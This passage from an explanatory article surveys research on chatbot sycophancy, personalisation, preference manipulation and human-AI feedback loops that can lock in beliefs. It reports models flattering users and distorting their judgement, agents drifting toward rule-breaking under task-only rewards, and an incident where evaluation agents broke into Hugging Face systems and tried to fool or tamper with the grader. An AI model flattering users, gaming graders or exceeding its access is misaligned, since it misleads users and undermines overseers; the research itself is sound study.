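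Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written for a made-up person and designed to invite agreement. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the message called for a correction or some doubt. Putting that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science and programming slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, whereas unrelated conversations had raised sycophancy in three of the models in Jain's study.

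Both studies used simplified memory, so they don't measure how much the memory features of commercial chatbots add to sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. The differences between models suggest that a chatbot can know a lot about someone without flattering them. If Ben's profile recorded that he wants to hear what is wrong with his plans, it ought to reduce flattery, as long as the system had learned this from a more reliable source than his thumbs-up ratings.

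Still, these results suggest that the extra personalisation OpenAI has promised may not solve the problem of flattery. Choosing a blunt personality would help people who know they are susceptible to flattery, but those who don't know might choose a flattering one.

Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which memories shaped an answer and letting them turn personalisation down. A system could also write a second answer without the profile to check whether the profile made the first more flattering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for a factual correction. Neither team tested these ideas.

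### Asking later and watching for longer

The Twitter audit supports asking people what they want to see, which many platforms already do on a small scale. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks. In the preprint of the audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe a method that addresses this by using clicks only to the extent that they agree with and predict what people say they want.

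Developers could also ask for ratings later, once people have seen how the advice worked out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give a reason to do this in *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that might distort someone's beliefs or take over their moral judgements and personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

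Regret of this kind suggests that ratings a week later would sometimes differ from ratings on the spot. But the study did not collect delayed ratings, and OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update don't report results from giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. Delayed ratings would also have problems. Fewer people would reply, and someone who had talked to a chatbot for months might not know which answer had helped. A person who still believed something false that the chatbot had told them might rate that answer highly.

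A system can also infer what people want by observing their behavior for longer, without asking them anything. The preprint describes a recommender system that uses when people return, assuming that they come back to a service they find valuable even if individual clicks are impulsive. This should help with content that people click on and then regret. It works less well when people return out of habit, since a gambler who can't stop also comes back every day. Like the survey method, it replaces one assumption about human error with another that may be more accurate.

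### Preferences that the machine helps to form

All these remedies assume that people have settled preferences for a machine to discover. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly form their preferences while using the machine. They cite research in which the wording of a question changed people's answers, and in which people came to like an option more because they had chosen it. They also argue that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values, and that these can conflict.

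One example is a feed that aims for immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast videos. Over time, its users may lose patience with anything longer. If the company then asked them what they wanted on reflection, they might sincerely say short videos. Elster's fox also changed its mind without noticing why, but it did so because it couldn't reach the grapes, whereas here the product causes the change.

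Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how a system may pursue a person's well-being. It should avoid setting a person's layers of preference against each other, and it should lead to results that the person still endorses later. It should not make factual errors behind the person's preferences worse. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. The fifth limit, which they call bounded influence, restricts how far the system may change what people want:

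$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr) \le B$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, and $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy. $d$ measures the distance between the preferences expected under each policy, and $B$ is the limit on total change. Suppose someone wants to spend half of their free time reading. If a year with the feed would lower that to 30% and a year with the baseline would lower it to 45%, the feed accounts for a difference of 15 percentage points at the end of the year. A separate limit applies to the difference at any one moment.

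The limit on influence is needed in addition to later endorsement because a system could win that endorsement by turning its users into people who approve of what it did. An earlier proposal that Kanwal and Tran discuss would allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. That would prevent this, but it would often leave the system doing nothing.

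Kanwal and Tran propose a framework but report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure someone's preferences or how large $B$ should be. Choosing the baseline is just as difficult. For teaching software, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor, since education is supposed to change what students care about. If the baseline for someone with an addiction were leaving the person alone, recovery would count as unwanted influence. They accept that a system may have to intervene in such cases, so its designers still have to decide which changes in a person are improvements.

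## Feedback loops: when people learn from models that learn from people

A feed that shortens its users' attention spans and then learns from what they watch creates a small feedback loop, and chatbots could create a much larger one. People ask them for facts and advice, the answers change what some people think, and companies train new models partly on what people write and how they rate the answers. If each round makes common opinions more common, an opinion could spread to nearly everyone without new evidence for it.

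Researchers call the possible end point lock-in, a state in which a belief, value or practice has become dominant and very hard to reverse. Lock-in doesn't require AI, since a town can be stuck with a feast that nobody wants. It is worse than the stagnation in the AI version of Rogers' paradox, where some people still discover that the world has changed, because under lock-in contrary evidence no longer has much effect.

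The canteen example shows how a feedback loop can amplify the majority choice. Suppose a machine suggests drinks, and people come to choose in the proportions it suggests. If it reproduces the split of 70% soda and 30% water, nothing changes on average. But at a temperature of 0.6, it suggests soda 80% of the time. Once people choose soda at that rate and the machine retrains on their choices, it suggests soda 91% of the time. After another round, it suggests soda 98% of the time.

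If people follow the machine only half the time and otherwise choose as they did before, soda's share settles at about 81%. So a loop that exaggerates the majority doesn't have to end in lock-in. The outcome depends largely on how much people and models rely on each other.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that can lock in a belief even though nobody exaggerates the majority. In its mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's opinion. The AI combines the opinions of all the users, who never talk to each other.

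Users treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it comes partly from them. Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that a diet works, and its next version learns this from Ben and people like him. When that version tells Ben the diet works, he becomes more confident, though nobody has learned anything new about the diet. His more confident statements then become training data for the following version.

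With $n$ users, the group locks in a false estimate if

$$n\, w_A\, w_U > 1.$$

Here $w_A$ is the weight the AI gives each user's opinion, and $w_U$ is the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means the other's opinion counts as much as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means it counts a tenth as much.

The left side is the share of the AI's confidence that returns to it through its users. If it is 0.5, each unit of confidence returns as 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2 including the original unit. The group is overconfident, but it still approaches the truth as measurements accumulate. If the left side is 1.1, old confidence grows without limit and eventually outweighs new measurements.

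A hundred users with both weights at 0.1 are exactly on the threshold. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the group's estimate approached the truth. At 1.0, it still tended towards the truth, but the group was overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong number.

The final estimate may be only very slightly wrong. With 100 users and a value of 1.1, it would typically miss the truth by no more than about 2% of the usual error in one measurement, because it still averages many early measurements. The greater danger is that the group can no longer correct itself if the truth changes.

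For a chatbot with millions of users, the threshold is also harder to reach than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. If the AI averages across its $n$ users, $w_A$ is $1/n$, and lock-in requires each user to trust the AI more than their own evidence.

The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had the language model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. On all four topics, they converged near one end of the range of opinion. In a debate about the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

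Averaging alone would have left that group near 0.5, so something in the language model's behaviour probably pushed the group to one side. The simulated people also received no new evidence, which makes agreement much easier than in real life.

The mathematical model includes fresh evidence, but it leaves out both people who check facts with each other and AI systems that learn from something other than people, such as whether a program runs. Qiu and colleagues consider the effect of such forces an open question.

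Training could also reduce the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to discount reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a simulated three-round loop, this training cut several measures of drift and error by an average of 65% to 77% in models based on Qwen and 79% to 91% in models based on Phi.

### Conversations before and after ChatGPT updates

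If the loop is already at work, the ideas in people's messages to chatbots might become less varied over time, especially after the release of a new version trained on recent human data. Qiu and colleagues looked for this decline in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models on a website over a year.

They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion. The researchers also checked whether the trend bent suddenly when the website switched to a new version, since most other influences change gradually.

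| What they examined | Diversity on the main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the year | Fell | Broadly agreed |
| GPT-3.5 conversations over the year | Rose | Mixed |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Trend bent downwards | Broadly agreed |
| Switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | Trend bent downwards | Agreed |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 | Trend bent downwards | Mixed |
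| The same heavy users after updates | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) | All fell, two of five significantly |

The bends are early evidence that updates affect what people write. The rise in diversity for GPT-3.5 is evidence against a general narrowing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some tasks between the two models, but they doubt this explains the large difference on moral and political subjects. People may also have discovered more uses for a chatbot. Diversity tended to rise with use among light users and to fall with use among heavy users.

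Even if an update caused a drop, that wouldn't prove a feedback loop. The new version might have been better at particular jobs, so people used it for those. Messages also show what people discuss, which can narrow without any change in what they believe. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

### Personal assistants that hold on to old values

Giving everyone a separate model can also fail to prevent lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) shows how, using a simulation of 1,000 users who each had a personal assistant that learned only from that user. The simulation applies Kanwal and Tran's concern about changing preferences to a whole population.

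A list of numbers $V$ describes what a user values, and $M$ is the assistant's estimate of it. A third list, $E$, describes the values that would serve the user best under present conditions. These change as society does. In each step,

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + r\,(V_t - M_t),$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t) + s\,(N_t - V_t) + \text{noise}.$$

The assistant closes a fraction $r$ of the gap between its estimate and the user's current values. The user moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the assistant's estimate, a fraction $w$ towards the best values by learning from experience, and a fraction $s$ towards the average values of their social contacts, $N$. Small random changes represent the user's own exploration.

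Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength". In the equations, it measures how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards the values it has on record. For example, if someone has begun to doubt a political party, their assistant may still pick news for a loyal supporter.

Suppose conditions change steadily, by $v$ per step. The assistant can keep pace only if it trails the user by $v/r$, so it pulls the user back by $\alpha v/r$ in each step. To keep moving in spite of this, the user must be far enough behind $E$ for learning to supply both $v$ and $\alpha v/r$. Leaving out noise and social contacts, the user's lag is therefore

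$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\right).$$

The table applies the equations with $w = 0.05$, the value in most of the paper's simulations.

| Assistant's pull ($\alpha$) | Speed of updating ($r$) | Steps behind during steady change | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

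The simulations showed the same pattern. As the pull grew stronger, users did worse and took longer to recover from sudden changes. Recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the speed of updating was below 0.1. After one very large change, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted for the remaining 120 steps of the run.

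That is extremely slow, but it isn't permanent lock-in, since Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the effects of a single shock always fade in their basic model. Under steady change, however, the lag never goes away.

Users may not notice the lag because they judge an assistant by how well it fits them. The gap between user and assistant is $v/r$, regardless of the pull. With the paper's usual settings, a user relies on the assistant 99.8% of the time whether they are 40 or 120 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Flattery makes it harder to escape by hiding any gap that opens.

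The delay can also spread to institutions. Suppose social expectations follow people's values as quickly as people learn from experience. Society then changes at half the speed that outside events would produce if assistants exert no pull, a third if $\alpha$ equals $r$, and a seventh if $\alpha$ is five times $r$.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the assistant knows nothing about the world except its user's past. A real assistant can also tell people things they didn't know. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in long-held conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

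The model also assumes that moving towards $E$ is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if society begins to abandon protections for human rights, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values could do some good.

They suggest weakening the assistant's pull when its user is far from $E$ and restoring it later. Meanwhile, the assistant has to update faster, or its outdated estimate will pull the user back once its influence is restored. In practice, nobody can measure $E$ directly, so a designer would need a substitute, such as signs that the old approach had stopped working for the user.

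### Agents that match what their environment rewards

A feedback loop can also shape how an AI agent behaves. Companies keep and copy agents that do well and drop the rest, so whatever the environment rewards becomes more common. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study this with agents that sometimes have to choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send or withhold a document.

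Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. Within a generation, it rewards the same action for every copy of an agent. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves two copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

| Copies that finish the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
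| 100% | 80% | Dies out the first time obedience is rewarded |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

A single copy does best by always finishing the task, but if every copy does so, the whole lineage lasts only five generations on average. If a share $f$ finishes the task, the long-run growth rate is

$$\log 2 + 0.8 \log f + 0.2 \log(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f = 0.8$. Apart from the constant, this is the score that behavioural cloning maximises when it learns from 80 records of one action and 20 of the other. Selection therefore produces agents that match the environment's rewards, much as a clone matches the people it learned from.

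Matching is best only if the same verdict applies to every copy. If each copy were judged separately, as might happen when each serves a different customer, the lineage would grow fastest by always finishing the task. If the verdict is shared in only half of the generations, it is best for 88% of copies to finish the task. The result can also change if unsuccessful copies sometimes survive.

### How agents lose what they have learned

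An agent can learn the reward frequencies by counting. In the simplest version, an agent that has met a situation $n$ times and seen the task rewarded $k$ times finishes the task with probability $(1+k)/(2+n)$. If people have rewarded obedience all 100 times, then $n = 100$ and $k = 0$, and the probability is about 1%. Brennan and colleagues call this learning process socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgements.

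The agent may later train in a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether it finished the task. Each exposure to that environment makes the agent more likely to break the rule.

| Times people rewarded obedience | Task-only exposures until half the copies break the rule | Exposures until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
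| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column assumes that someone checks one copy at each exposure. With ten times as much human training, a full reversal takes ten times as long, but the first violation takes only about three times as long. If someone checks 100 copies each time, a first violation becomes likely after about four exposures, even for agents that people have rewarded 1,000 times.

An agent that forgets is much easier to corrupt. If it moves 10% of the way towards the latest reward after each exposure, seven task-only exposures are enough to make half the copies break the rule, however long people trained it. But an agent that remembers everything adapts slowly when people's judgements change, the fault Tomašev and colleagues found in slow assistants.

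Brennan and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small neural networks. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 139 human exposures to each situation and 21 task-only ones. Networks that trained on only the newest example each time broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four task-only exposures.

A recent incident shows why this matters. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Brennan and colleagues, an independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Nobody has established how the agents acquired their behaviour.

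### When a fixed prohibition does better

Designers could instead forbid an action so that no later training can bring it back. How well this works depends on whether they are right about the rule. Brennan and colleagues compared the options for 100 copies that meet the same situation 139 times.

| How the agent starts | Chance of surviving if people never reward the action and one violation ends the deployment | Chance of surviving if people reward the action 5% of the time |
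|---|---|---|
| With an open mind | Less than 0.01% | 92% |
| As if it had already seen obedience rewarded 10,000 times | 25% | 0.1% |
| With a prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the whole deployment fails if people reward the forbidden action and none of the 100 copies takes it. Real companies could usually repair such a mistake, so the model probably exaggerates the danger of a wrong rule. The agent in the model also can't ask anyone before acting. Still, the comparison supports fixed prohibitions on actions that are clearly wrong and very harmful, and learning where people's judgements are uncertain or likely to change.

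Brennan and colleagues warn that an agent learns bad conduct from a badly designed or manipulated environment as effectively as it learns good conduct from a good one. Their model assumes that the agent can't change what people reward, but in a real feedback loop it can. For example, people who grow used to flattery might reward it even more.

### What the models imply for pooled and personal training

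In Qiu's model, a personal assistant with a single user causes lock-in only if $w_A w_U$ exceeds 1. With both weights at 0.1, the product is 0.01, a hundredth of the value for an AI that 100 people share. But a personal assistant is meant to give its user's views a lot of weight, and the user may come to trust it much more than a public chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that personalising only shrinks the echo chamber. That could still make a large difference, because a society whose members are each stuck in a different opinion keeps a variety of ideas that it would lose if they were all stuck in the same one. But the individuals may be no better off, and may find it harder to talk to each other.

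The equations of Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar difference. Personal assistants keep users close to their own past, while assistants that also promote their developer's values pull them all towards the same point. Suppose two groups that never meet would be best served by values at +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the assistants give equal weight to the developer's values and the user's, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, halfway to the developer's values.

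In another simulation, two users had no contact, but their separate assistants learned from each other's output. When the assistants learned from each other faster than from their users, they became more alike and no longer represented either user accurately.

Brennan and colleagues argue that what an agent's environment rewards matters more than whether training is pooled or personal. If a pooled environment rewards one action 80% of the time and another 20%, agents that match those frequencies will keep taking both, but a person who always wants the second will usually get the first. A personal environment can teach an agent what one person wants, including flattery.

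### Which predictions researchers have tested on people

The best evidence that bias can pass from people to a machine and back is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, 50 people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.

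The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then gave their own answer for each set before seeing the network's. Over time, these first answers also became more likely to be "sad".

| Who was judging | Share of sets judged sad |
|---|---|
| The original participants | 53.1% |
| The network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New participants before working with the network | 49.9% |
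| The same people while working with it | 56.3% |
| The same people in the last block of trials | 61.4% |

When other people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. Participants who believed the network was another person also picked up less of its bias.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it again on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it called every set sad. When the answers were almost all correct, with the same slight excess of "sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A noisy record contains little else that a machine can use to predict answers, so it gains accuracy by choosing the more common one, like the canteen machine that serves everyone soda.

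The experiment covered only one pass through the loop, because nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers. Judging faces for half a second is also very different from forming moral or political values. And a loop is not necessarily harmful, since people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate themselves.

In *To maximize or randomize?*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) tested the theory of selection that Brennan and colleagues build on. Their 82 volunteers guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear next. One star appeared 70% of the time. Some volunteers earned nothing for a wrong guess, and others earned half as much as for a right one. The theory predicts that people will mix their guesses when a wrong guess earns nothing, and always choose the more common star when it earns half.

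The volunteers who earned nothing for a wrong guess did mix their guesses more, although always choosing the common star would have earned more on average in both cases. Lo and colleagues take this as a sign that people apply habits shaped by shared risks to choices where the risk is theirs alone. But volunteers who thought they had found a pattern also mixed their guesses more, so some may simply have been trying to exploit it. The study did not test whether AI agents behave the same way, and Brennan and colleagues have so far only proposed an experiment on language models.

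Tomašev and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations. Testing them on people would require following users long enough to see their values change. Qiu's hypothesis still needs a randomised experiment over several rounds of training. AI companies are well placed to run one, but Qiu and colleagues point out that outside researchers could also use a browser extension to change a chatbot's answers for only some users.
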